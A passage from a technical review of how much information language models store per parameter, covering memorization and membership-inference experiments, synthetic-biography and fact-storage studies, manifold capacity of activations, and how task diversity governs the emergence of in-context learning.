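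The result depends on the reference model, because the method counts any general knowledge that a weak reference fails to capture as memorization. Morris and colleagues used two kinds of reference, a model of the same size trained on all the available text and a larger model that predicts the evaluation text best. They trained on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and removed duplicates again after cutting the passages to length, because 1% to 2% would otherwise have been repeats.

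With the larger model as the reference, unintended memorization rose at first as the training set grew and then fell. The loss on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the training set exceeded it, at around 100,000 passages, depending on model size. This rise and fall in loss is an example of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to memorize each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this shared information helps it predict new text.

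The turning point follows the ratio of data to capacity in models of different sizes, which supports this explanation. But more data also makes general patterns easier to distinguish from coincidences, so the improvement on new text is not enough to show that full memory caused the change. The experiments measured how well models predict new text and did not test in-context learning.

The abstract of the 2025 version calls this point the beginning of "grokking". That term usually refers to generalization that arrives late in training on a fixed data set, whereas here the size of the data set changes. The abstract of the ICML version, *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), no longer uses the word.

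In extraction tests, models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share of training passages they could complete fell until it matched the share for passages outside the training set. Completing a training passage was then no longer evidence that the model had memorized it.

### Predicting membership inference

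Membership inference means working out whether a passage was in a model's training data. The simplest method flags a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. Morris and colleagues measured the method's success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that were in the training data with the share of training passages that were flagged. In their setting, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

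They fitted the score with an S-shaped curve. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $r$ proportional to the size of the data set divided by the model's capacity, the fitted curve is

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + 1.34\;\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r - 33.14)\big)\Big)$$

The 2025 version prints the ratio inverted, as capacity divided by data. With these constants, the score would then approach 1 as the data set grows to infinity, but the text describes it as approaching 0.5. Dividing data by capacity gives the described behaviour and reproduces the paper's predictions to within about 2%.

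According to those predictions, the score depends only on the number of parameters per training example. Morris and colleagues tested the curve on two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters:

| Parameters per example | Capacity per example at 3.6 bits per parameter | Predicted score | Measured score, smaller model | Measured score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
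| 20.3 | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 82.5 | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

They describe the errors as generally within 1.5 points, but the prediction of 0.75 was too high by 3.9 points for the larger model and 9.3 for the smaller one. The curve is steepest there, so small errors in the ratio change the prediction most. The curve still predicts where membership inference works and fails in a model about 80 times as large as the largest in the random-token experiments.

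Modern language models usually train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 64-token example corresponds to 0.64 parameters, or about 2 bits of capacity, and the curve predicts a score of 0.5. This method should therefore be unable to detect an average passage from such a model's training data.

The prediction does not cover passages that appear many times in the training data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) cites evidence that memorization increases with the number of copies, and that commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Membership inference can also succeed when extraction fails. It reached a score of 0.97 in one setting where Morris and colleagues could not extract any passage.

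### Facts in synthetic biographies

A fact is useful only if the model can retrieve it when someone asks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this kind of storage with biographies of invented people. Each person has a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a pronoun. The text also gives the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information. The choices amount to

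$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

per person. Sentence templates turn these values into English. In the main data set the templates and their order change every time a biography appears, so repeating the text word for word would not help the model.

Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that carry facts. A good prediction of "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds nothing to the total, but a good prediction of the university's name does. If $p_1$ is the model's loss on names and $p_2$ its total loss on a person's attributes, both in nats, the number of bits per parameter for $N$ people and $P$ parameters is

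$$R = \frac{N \log_2\!\big(N_0/e^{p_1}\big) + N \log_2\!\big(S_0/e^{p_2}\big)}{P}$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. If a model predicts every attribute perfectly, its attribute loss $p_2$ is 0 and the count is the full $\log_2 S_0 = 47.6$ bits per person. A loss of 10 nats lowers the count to 33.2 bits. Names add about 5 bits per person in a data set of 4 million people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters would therefore store the names and attributes of about 3.8 million people.

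Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many depths and widths on up to 20 million biographies. The best of them reached about 2 bits per parameter, as long as training presented each fact about 1,000 times:

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 presentations of each fact | 2 |
| 100 presentations of each fact | 1 |
| 1,000 presentations, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 presentations, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |

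The rounding results show that a trained model can hold these facts without the fine digits of its weights. Rounding each weight to eight bits preserves the 2 bits of knowledge, but rounding to four bits does not, at least with the rounding method used.

Architecture mattered less than training time. After 1,000 presentations, even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers and embeddings can store facts too. After 100 presentations, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the newer LLaMA and Mistral, and further experiments showed that the difference came from their gated feed-forward layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. A version with 32 such blocks used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as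 much. Storage therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters.

The composition of the data had the largest effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 presentations. With a special token in front of every useful passage, it stored only two times less. Increasing the number of presentations to 1,000 also helped, leaving the model with 1.3 times less. A model trained on web text may therefore hold far less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

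Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put these sources at 20.5 billion words, so the comparison relies on an estimate, rather than a measurement, of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

### Why 3.6 and 2 bits can both be right

Both figures come from the losses of trained models. Morris and colleagues describe the lower one as an estimate made through quantization (rounding weights to fewer bits), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculate it from the losses and use quantization as a separate test.

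The tasks differ in what the weights have to do. A model of random sequences only has to continue each sequence in order from its beginning. A model of the biographies has to retrieve a person's university from the name, whatever the wording and whichever facts came before, and it also has to write English sentences. Some of its weights are used for these purposes and add nothing to the count of stored bits. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the stored knowledge was fully extractable, meaning the models could answer questions about the people after fine-tuning. Nobody has tested how much of a random sequence a model could retrieve if asked for the 40th token alone.

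The amount of training also differed. For data sets near capacity, the random-token experiments repeated each sequence tens of thousands of times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Longer training on biographies might raise the figure, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe it as the level at which the loss had stopped improving. No experiment has varied the task, the counting method and the amount of training separately, so we don't know how much of the gap each one explains.

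Both figures can therefore be correct, each for its own data. The match between 2 bits of biographical knowledge per parameter and the perceptron's 2 bits per weight has no known explanation and may be a coincidence.

### The smallest transformer that stores every fact

Both estimates imply that storage grows linearly with the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning and short training produced the linear relationship in earlier work. They looked for the smallest model that could store a given set of facts without error.

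Basareh and colleagues used a one-layer, one-head version of GPT-2 and data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each entity is the subject of three facts, one for each relation, and each object is drawn at random from all the entities, so $n$ entities give $3n$ facts. Given a subject and a relation, the model has to rank the right object first.

For each data set, they started with token vectors of 32 dimensions, halved the width until training failed, and then searched for the smallest width that worked. Every training step used all the facts, and a run succeeded if the model recalled every fact for 50 consecutive steps within the first 40,000. An automatic search tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, with 60 trials for each of two types of schedule and three random seeds per trial.

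The smallest width $d_{\min}$ for $N$ facts followed

$$d_{\min} = 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

For large data sets, doubling the number of facts adds only about two dimensions to the width. The measured widths were 3.3 for 45 facts, 10.3 for 1,560 and 19 for 49,920. A statistical test that compares a curve's errors with the variation between seeds did not reject this formula ($p = 0.67$), but it rejected a straight line and power laws. It did not reject power laws when the data stopped at 6,240 facts.

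The minimum width depended heavily on tuning. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$, so doubling the number of facts multiplied it by about 1.7. Random batches also increased the required width, because an unlucky batch could make the loss jump, and recovering took many steps. Near the minimum width, the number of steps needed for perfect recall rose steeply, so a model that only needs more training will look too small if training stops early.

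They also tested facts that could be inferred from other facts. In one data set, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one relation combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, well-tuned models needed a smaller width for both data sets than for random facts. Models with limited tuning needed the same width for all three, which suggests that they stored the redundant facts separately.

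### Where the facts are stored

The logarithmic formula gives the model's width. The total number of parameters grows much faster, because the embedding table has one vector of $d$ numbers for each entity and relation. For a data set of 49,920 facts and 16,640 entities, the table has about 316,000 parameters, while the attention and feed-forward layers have 4,617 weights.

The facts in this data set contain about 700,000 bits. If the 4,617 weights outside the embedding table held all of them, each would have to store 152 bits, more than even a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, storage rose from 0.72 bits per parameter for the smallest data set to between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest, where it appeared to level off.

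A fixed number of bits per parameter is in fact enough to produce a logarithmic width. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and each fact selects one of $n$ objects, so the data contain $3\log_2 n$ bits per entity. The table gives each entity $d$ numbers. If every number stores $\beta$ bits and we ignore the weights outside the table, the required width is

$$d = \frac{3 \log_2 n}{\beta}$$

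For 16,640 entities and $\beta = 2.2$, this gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19. The logarithmic growth in width is therefore compatible with linear growth in total storage.

Another of their experiments allows a test of this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the mix of entities and relations, which changes the size of the table. The last column follows from their widths and parameter formulas:

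| Entities | Relations | Minimum width | Bits per parameter, counting all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.17 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 2.13 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 2.09 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 1.83 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 1.81 |

For the same number of facts, the minimum width changes almost eightfold, but storage per parameter stays near 2 bits. The embedding table contains 99% of the parameters in the first row and only 26% in the last, so the facts can evidently be stored in whichever parameters are available.

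Depth fits the same pattern. At a width of 8, a model with one layer stored 730 facts and a model with 16 layers stored 4,850, only 6.6 times as many. But the table holds a large share of the parameters in these small models, and each fact carries more bits when there are more entities to choose from. Counting all parameters, the model with one layer stored 2.0 bits per parameter and the model with 16 layers stored 1.9. The deeper models also used more of their training budget before they converged, so a larger budget might have raised their capacity.

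Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may have much greater capacity for knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, but their own total of about 2.2 bits per parameter does not support this. It is close to the figure of Allen-Zhu and Li and below that of Morris and colleagues. Limited tuning also does not reproduce the earlier linear results, since it made the weights outside the table grow roughly as $N^{1.5}$, which is worse than linear. Basareh and colleagues rightly criticize fixed training lengths, which give each fact fewer presentations as the data set grows. This criticism affects the estimate of Morris and colleagues less than it might seem, because Morris and colleagues take the highest total over all data sets.

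A language model normally has a fixed vocabulary and spells out names with several tokens, so new facts do not add embedding vectors. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the width still grows logarithmically in that case. Logarithmic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because weights of fixed precision would eventually have too few bits to store the facts.

The constant of about 2 bits varies by architecture. A model with the newer OLMo-3 design could store 6,240 facts with a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 has separate tables for input and output, or about twice that if it shares one table, as the version of GPT-2 tested does.

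### What the estimates bound

All these figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best weights. The tuning experiments show how large the shortfall can be, and it may differ between model sizes. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, larger models need fewer presentations to memorize a sentence, and the largest can do so after one. Comparing models after a fixed number of presentations therefore measures how fast they memorize as well as how much they can store.

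The only certain upper limit on what a model can store is the number of bits in its weights. Basareh and colleagues report that Kajitsuka and Sato proved that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorize $N$ labelled sequences. This result is compatible with the limit because it relies on weights whose precision grows with the data. For example, a million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters could store them only if each held 1,000 bits. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that some sets of $N$ sequences need a number of parameters roughly proportional to $N$, even if the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Measured capacities of a few bits per parameter are consistent with this linear growth.

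The criterion for recall also affects the number. Basareh and colleagues require every fact to be correct, so a model that misses one fact in 10,000 counts as a failure, although it holds nearly all the information. Code-length methods count partial knowledge. However, Basareh and colleagues count a fact as stored if the right object ranks first, even when the model gives it a low probability, and a code-length method would count little information for such a fact.

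These differences matter when someone uses the figures to estimate the size of a model whose parameter count is secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates parameter counts from the facts a model can recall, combines the results of Morris and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that holds 20 billion bits of facts would then have between 5 and 10 billion parameters. If most of those facts had appeared only about 100 times in training, the model would store 1 bit per parameter and need 20 billion parameters. The range describes small models trained on little besides the measured data until their memory was full, and a commercial model may be far from that state.

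## Spectra and manifold capacity of activations

A model's activations change with the prompt but its weights don't, so we can't learn how the model handles a particular prompt from the spectrum of its weights. Researchers have applied both spectral and capacity methods to activations, using singular values to find the directions that a set of activations shares and Gardner's mathematics to measure how well activations separate categories.

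### Two shared directions in in-context regression

In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on regression prompts like those of Garg and colleagues, with 20 coordinates per input and 40 examples per prompt. During training, all inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the network on new prompts from this subspace and on prompts from the 10 perpendicular dimensions.

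For each prompt, they collected the activation vectors at the 41 input positions, just before the network turns each vector into a prediction, and stacked them into a matrix. For prompts from the training subspace, two singular values dominated, and their right singular vectors were nearly the same for every prompt. For prompts perpendicular to that subspace, the spectrum was flatter, the singular values were generally larger, and the leading directions changed from one prompt to the next. A second network, trained on all 20 dimensions, had two shared directions for both kinds of prompt, so the pattern depends on the training data.

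To turn this into a score, Hill and colleagues pooled 20 prompts and computed reference directions $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$. For a new prompt with leading directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, the score is

$$s = (v_1^* \cdot v_1)^2 + (v_2^* \cdot v_2)^2$$

It is 2 if both directions match the reference and about 0.008 for random directions in the network's 256 dimensions. They also tested whether the two cosine similarities could identify unfamiliar prompts. They fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the similarities of prompts from the training subspace and counted how many other prompts fell within its 95% region:

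| Inputs during training | Prompts from the 10-dimensional subspace | Prompts from the perpendicular dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional subspace | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

For the first network, this test would flag about 81% of unfamiliar prompts and 6% of familiar ones. If one prompt in 100 were unfamiliar, only about one in eight flagged prompts would be unfamiliar.

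Across prompts from both subspaces, higher scores had a statistically significant correlation with lower prediction errors. However, the score may only distinguish familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. If familiar prompts have high scores and low errors and unfamiliar prompts have the reverse, pooling the two groups produces a correlation even if the score doesn't predict error within either group.

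The two directions carry most of the prediction. When Hill and colleagues removed everything else from the activations of the network trained on all dimensions, the mean squared change in its predictions was 0.09, or about 0.5% of the labels' variance of 20. This is still about seven times the error Garg and colleagues measured in a similar network after 40 examples, which suggests that a small part of the network's accuracy depends on other directions.

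We should expect some of this pattern in the last layer, because the final step multiplies each activation vector by one fixed readout vector, and only the component along that vector affects the prediction. In the network trained on the subspace, the top two directions accounted for about 90% of the readout vector's squared length on familiar prompts and 35% on perpendicular ones. The shared directions may therefore reflect how the network outputs its answer more than how it computes it. Hill and colleagues did not track the pattern through training, so we don't know whether it appears at the same time as the changes in weight spectra.

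### Whether the network runs a general algorithm

Earlier work had proposed that transformers learn to apply a known method, such as least squares or gradient descent, to the examples in the prompt. Least squares works equally well in every subspace, but the transformer's error rose sharply on perpendicular inputs. Its error also rose when Hill and colleagues multiplied all inputs by a constant, which barely affected least squares. Training on three different input scales reduced the error caused by rescaling.

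The failure on perpendicular inputs may occur because the gradient for the weights that read an input is proportional to that input, so directions that never occur in training give these weights no gradient. Nearly all the weights for the missing dimensions therefore stay close to their random starting values. Labels pass through the same weights, which adds one direction that does receive a gradient. The same thing would happen in the solvable model of Mainali and Teixeira, which never learns a direction with zero variance but still infers new rules from the prompt in the directions it has learned. A network can therefore fail outside the training subspace and still use a regression procedure inside it.

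Hill and colleagues tested a version of this idea by running least squares on inputs with the unfamiliar components removed. On inputs that mixed both subspaces, the error of least squares differed from the transformer's, so the transformer was not simply ignoring the unfamiliar components. Untrained input weights could explain the difference, because they let those components disturb the rest of the computation.

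In another experiment, the inputs covered all 20 dimensions but the rules used only 10 of them. Every input weight now received training, yet the network still failed on rules from the other 10 dimensions. Even an ideal learner would fail here, because it should ignore dimensions that none of its training rules used. Ignoring them reduces the number of examples needed on familiar rules. The network's error levelled off after about as many examples as the training rules had dimensions, whether 5, 10 or 15, while least squares needs 20 examples because it also fits the dimensions the rules don't use.

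The training data also determined how the network treated noise. A network trained on noisy labels behaved like ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimated multipliers. Ridge regression is the best method for the noisy data, but the network behaved the same way when the test labels had no noise, where plain least squares does better.

These results show that the transformer did not learn least squares as a general algorithm that works on any data. It may still infer the rule from the prompt with a procedure adapted to its training data. This procedure is approximate even on prompts like those it was trained on. When a prompt has more examples than dimensions, least squares is exact except for rounding, and its error was several orders of magnitude below the transformer's.

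Hill and colleagues also ran a preliminary check on the language model Qwen3-4B, using prompts that required it to decode words in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places. The model decoded 43% of words with a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10% with a shift of 4, which is rarer. The rarer shift produced larger singular values and less consistent directions, as in the regression networks. The prompts differed in difficulty as well as familiarity, so either could explain these results.

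### How manifold capacity is defined

Manifold capacity measures how well activations distinguish one category from another, which shared directions do not show. It extends the capacity of a perceptron from single patterns to groups of patterns. A manifold here is the set of activation vectors for one category, such as all occurrences of the same word.

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, applied the measure to transformers. Take $P$ groups and give each a random label, plus or minus, which all its members share. Then check whether a flat boundary separates the plus groups from the minus groups. With many dimensions it almost always does, and with few it almost never does. If $N_c$ is the number of dimensions at which half of the random groupings are separable, the manifold capacity is

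$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

A bisection search finds $N_c$. With 80 groups, for example, the search might start at 400 dimensions. If more than half of the groupings are separable, the next test uses 200 dimensions, and if fewer than half are separable there, the following test uses 300. Mamou and colleagues stopped when between 45% and 55% of the groupings were separable. If the search ended at 100 dimensions, the capacity would be 80/100 = 0.8 groups per dimension.

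If each group is a single point, the capacity is Cover's value of 2. At the other extreme, if each group consists of $M$ unrelated points, the boundary must classify $PM$ points and needs $PM/2$ dimensions, so the capacity is $2/M$. Mamou and colleagues used 50 examples per group, which makes the lower limit 0.04. Networks with random weights usually have capacities close to this limit.

Between these limits, capacity depends on the shape and arrangement of the groups. Suppose each group is a small ball of radius $R$ (relative to the distance of its centre from the origin) that extends in $D$ dimensions. The member closest to the boundary then has a stability about $R\sqrt{D}$ lower than the centre, so the boundary must classify the centres with a margin of $R\sqrt{D}$. For many dimensions and a small radius, Gardner's formula at that margin gives the approximate capacity:

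| Radius | Dimensions per group | Required margin | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 |

Halving the radius therefore raises capacity as much as quartering the number of dimensions. Correlation between the centres also lowers capacity, because it is hard to give opposite labels to two groups that lie in nearly the same direction.

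The measure comes from the study of brains and vision networks. Mainali worked on geometric methods from neuroscience in a 2023 fellowship project, and the program's retrospective cautioned that such methods do not transfer one-to-one. One difference is that neuroscientists often do not know how later brain areas read a group of neurons, so they can reasonably assume the best possible linear readout. A language model has a fixed, known readout, which may be far from the best one.

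### Why it does not count stored bits

Mamou and colleagues describe manifold capacity as the amount of information stored about categories per unit. But the perceptron added for the test stores the random labels, and the network under study never receives them.

Activations can have high manifold capacity even when they have lost information. If a network mapped every picture of a cat to one point and every picture of a dog to another, its capacity would reach the limit for single points, but nobody could tell from the activations which cat was in the picture. Unlike the number of bits in the weights, manifold capacity also depends on the researcher's choice of groups, so the same activations can have a high capacity for word identity and a low one for parts of speech.

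With the same weights, BERT's capacity for words can rise or fall across layers, depending on whether the word is hidden in the input. Mamou and colleagues measured capacity from the activations at the word's position. It rose from layer to layer when the word was hidden, as the model inferred the word, but started high and fell when the word was visible, because later layers mixed in information from the surrounding text.

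Manifold capacity fell in later layers, but classifiers trained on 80% of the visible-word data recognized parts of speech more accurately in those layers. With only 10% for training, their accuracy fell along with capacity. Information can thus become harder to separate while remaining available to a classifier with plenty of training data.

### Separability under different prompts

In-context learning provides a direct test of how separability changes while the weights stay fixed. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (*The Geometry of Prompting*, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B sentences to classify by sentiment, topic or intent, with five categories for each. Some prompts had only an instruction that listed the categories, and others had 1 to 40 labelled examples. The baseline was the sentence alone.

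The capacity measurements used groupings that set one category against the other four. Five categories allow only five such groupings, whereas the theory assumes a very large number of groups. The values are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than as absolute capacities.

Kirsanov and colleagues first averaged the activations over the tokens of the sentence itself. Examples in the prompt raised the capacity of these activations in the early and middle layers, while an instruction had little effect. Capacity rose by about the same amount with correct labels, arbitrary letters, or consistently swapped category names (such as "Anger" for every joyful sentence), so seeing similar sentences was enough to make the categories more separable.

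The activations of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, gave different results. Here capacity and accuracy often moved apart:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Last-token capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Higher than with five or fewer examples | Higher than without a prompt |
| Five or fewer examples | Lower than with an instruction | Higher than with an instruction |
| More than five examples | Higher than with an instruction | Higher than with an instruction |
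| Examples with swapped category names | Low | About the same as with correct names |
| Examples with letters as labels | Needs more examples | Much lower than with category names |

The contrast between accuracy and capacity was greatest among prompts with five examples. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, but the final capacity barely changed. Even the least accurate prompts had a higher capacity than the instruction. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the activations separated the categories well but the model's fixed readout didn't use that separation.

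This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not test whether a separate readout trained on the same activations would succeed. Their accuracy measure also counted any answer outside the five categories as wrong. Guessing among the five would give 20% accuracy, so in the worst runs the model probably often answered with some other word. This is consistent with a readout problem, and it also means that part of the failure was in the form of the answer.

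Examples of one task could also raise the capacity for others in the middle layers. Examples labelled by topic, for instance, could make sentiment more separable. At the last token in later layers, however, more examples of one task lowered the capacity for the others. The model apparently first makes many features of the sentence more separable and then drops those irrelevant to the answer.

Prompt tuning adapts a model by training a few vectors that precede the input while the model's weights stay fixed. It produced higher accuracy than in-context examples but a lower last-token capacity, and it mainly changed the later layers. A method can therefore improve performance more than another while improving separability less, if it aligns the activations with the readout.

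### Separability during reasoning steps

A model that writes out intermediate steps adds to its own context, so its activations can change as it reasons. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracks these changes in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluates 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 operations. The model got 254 final answers right (99%) when it wrote out the operations one at a time, compared with 59% when it answered without written steps.

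At fixed points in the text, such as just before each result, Chun and colleagues divided the 256 activation vectors into two groups, according to whether a particular operation had the value true or false. They calculated the critical dimension with a formula instead of a search. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and activation vectors $x_i$, it is

$$N^* = \left\langle \lVert \Pi(t) \rVert^2 \right\rangle_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}$$

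Here $\Pi(t)$ is the point closest to a random vector $t$ among all combinations of the vectors $y_i x_i$ with nonnegative coefficients. If all 256 vectors were perpendicular, each would contribute 1/2 on average, which gives $N^* = 128$ and a capacity of 0.016. This agrees with the lower limit of $2/M$ for two groups of $M = 128$ points.

The capacity for an operation's value rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and soon fell back. A second, smaller peak appeared when the model needed that value for a later operation. Chun and colleagues found the same pattern when the model checked applicants' ages, incomes and savings against eligibility rules, a task on which it got all 256 answers right.

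The first peak is expected, because the model is about to write "True" or "False" and its activations have to separate the two. The second peak could have reflected only preparation for writing the earlier value again, so Chun and colleagues had the model leave out the earlier values or replace the whole line of working with asterisks. The peak remained, which suggests that the model uses the separated values in its computation. They did not test this by altering the separation and checking whether the answer changed.

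Between the two peaks, capacity fell almost to the random baseline, but trained classifiers could still recover the value with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. To see how both can be true, suppose two groups lie at 0.5 and −0.5 along one coordinate, with a spread of 0.1, and vary along 20 other coordinates with a spread of 10. A classifier trained on enough data uses the first coordinate and makes almost no mistakes. A random projection mixes the coordinates, so the groups are separable only if it keeps nearly all 21 dimensions, and the capacity is only about 0.1. If the spread along the other coordinates shrank to 0.1, a few dimensions would be enough. Capacity can therefore change even when the information in the activations stays the same.

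Chun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 between how strongly the model attended to an earlier operation and how separable that operation's value was at that moment. They take this to mean that the model preferentially attends to values that are still separable. But they measured separability at the position of the later operation, so a simpler explanation is that attention copies the value there and makes it separable.

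The pattern also appeared in less accurate models. The model gpt-oss-20b got 78% of the logical expressions right, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 65% of the eligibility decisions right when it wrote its reasoning freely, yet both had peaks at the expected points. The peaks do not guarantee a correct final answer. In the runs with asterisks, however, operations that the model solved more accurately had higher capacity, so separability and performance were more closely related than in the prompting experiments.

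Throughout the reasoning, the activations had only about 10 effective dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model saves space by separating values only when they are needed. This explanation is doubtful for problems of this size, because giving each of the 31 values its own direction would use at most 31 of the activation vector's thousands of dimensions. Another possible reason is interference, since an old value that stayed prominent could disturb the next operation even with plenty of room.

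## Whether limited capacity causes in-context learning

A network trained on a few tasks can store all of them in its weights and use the prompt only to recognize which one it faces. One hypothesis is that in-context learning appears when training covers more tasks than the weights can hold, because the network then has to work out each task from the prompt. Morris and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why language models generalize once their capacity is full, but the direct evidence on in-context learning comes from small transformers trained on different numbers of distinct tasks, a quantity called task diversity.

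### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression prompts. They varied the number of rules behind the prompts and kept the total number of training sequences fixed. They then compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor has a list of the $M$ training rules $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and averages them, with more weight on rules that fit the examples in the prompt:

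$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_m$ is the total squared error of rule $m$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which needs no list and works equally well for new rules.

Suppose the training rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by −1", the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has one example with input 1 and label 0.5. The memorizing predictor estimates a multiplier of 0.96, and ridge regression estimates 0.40. If the true multiplier is 0.5, further examples bring the ridge regression estimate to 0.5 but push the memorizing predictor's estimate towards 1, the nearest training rule.

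With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor and could not solve new tasks, but it could solve them when trained on many more rules. For small transformers, the threshold was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 rules. Above it, they learned much as they did with an unlimited supply of rules.

This result is surprising because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list of rules, so training that fully minimized the loss would always end in memorization. Either the network cannot represent the memorizing solution above the threshold, or training does not reach it. Extending training from 500,000 to 2 million steps left the learning curves similar, as we would expect from a capacity limit, but very slow memorization could look the same.

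In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 480 models, varying both the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048) and how similar the tasks were. Models needed fewer tasks to generalize when the tasks were less similar. This is compatible with a capacity limit, since similar rules take fewer bits to store, but it means the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a network has to memorize.

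### A race between memorization and generalization

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that the threshold depends on learning speed. Their training data consist of $K$ items, each a random 63-dimensional vector with a random plus or minus label. A prompt shows $N = 100$ labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can find the label in the prompt or retrieve it from its weights. They tested in-context learning with new items, and memorization with familiar items whose labels were missing from the prompt.

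Their one-layer transformer memorized when $K$ was well below 10,000 and learned in context when it was well above. To explain the transition, they built a simpler model that adds the outputs of two separate circuits (groups of weights that perform one function). Feed-forward layers memorize the labels and produce a score $\phi(x_q)$ for the query $x_q$. An attention head looks for the query among the items $x_j$ in the prompt and copies its label $\ell_j$. The total score is

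$$z = \phi(x_q) + w \sum_j A_j\, \ell_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{e^{\beta x_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k \cdot x_q}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how selectively the head attends and $w$ sets how strongly it copies. Both start near zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward layers give to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on memorization. As the feed-forward layers memorize, $c_1$ falls and the attention head learns more slowly, because fewer errors remain to correct. The attention head has almost no effect on memorization until in-context learning appears.

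Nguyen and Reddy add up the errors available to the attention head as $I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$. Starting from $w = 0$ and a small value $\beta_0$ of $\beta$, the network acquires in-context learning only if

$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0} < I_K(\infty)$$

The left side is the time in-context learning takes when nothing is memorized. The right side measures how long the feed-forward layers take to memorize $K$ items.

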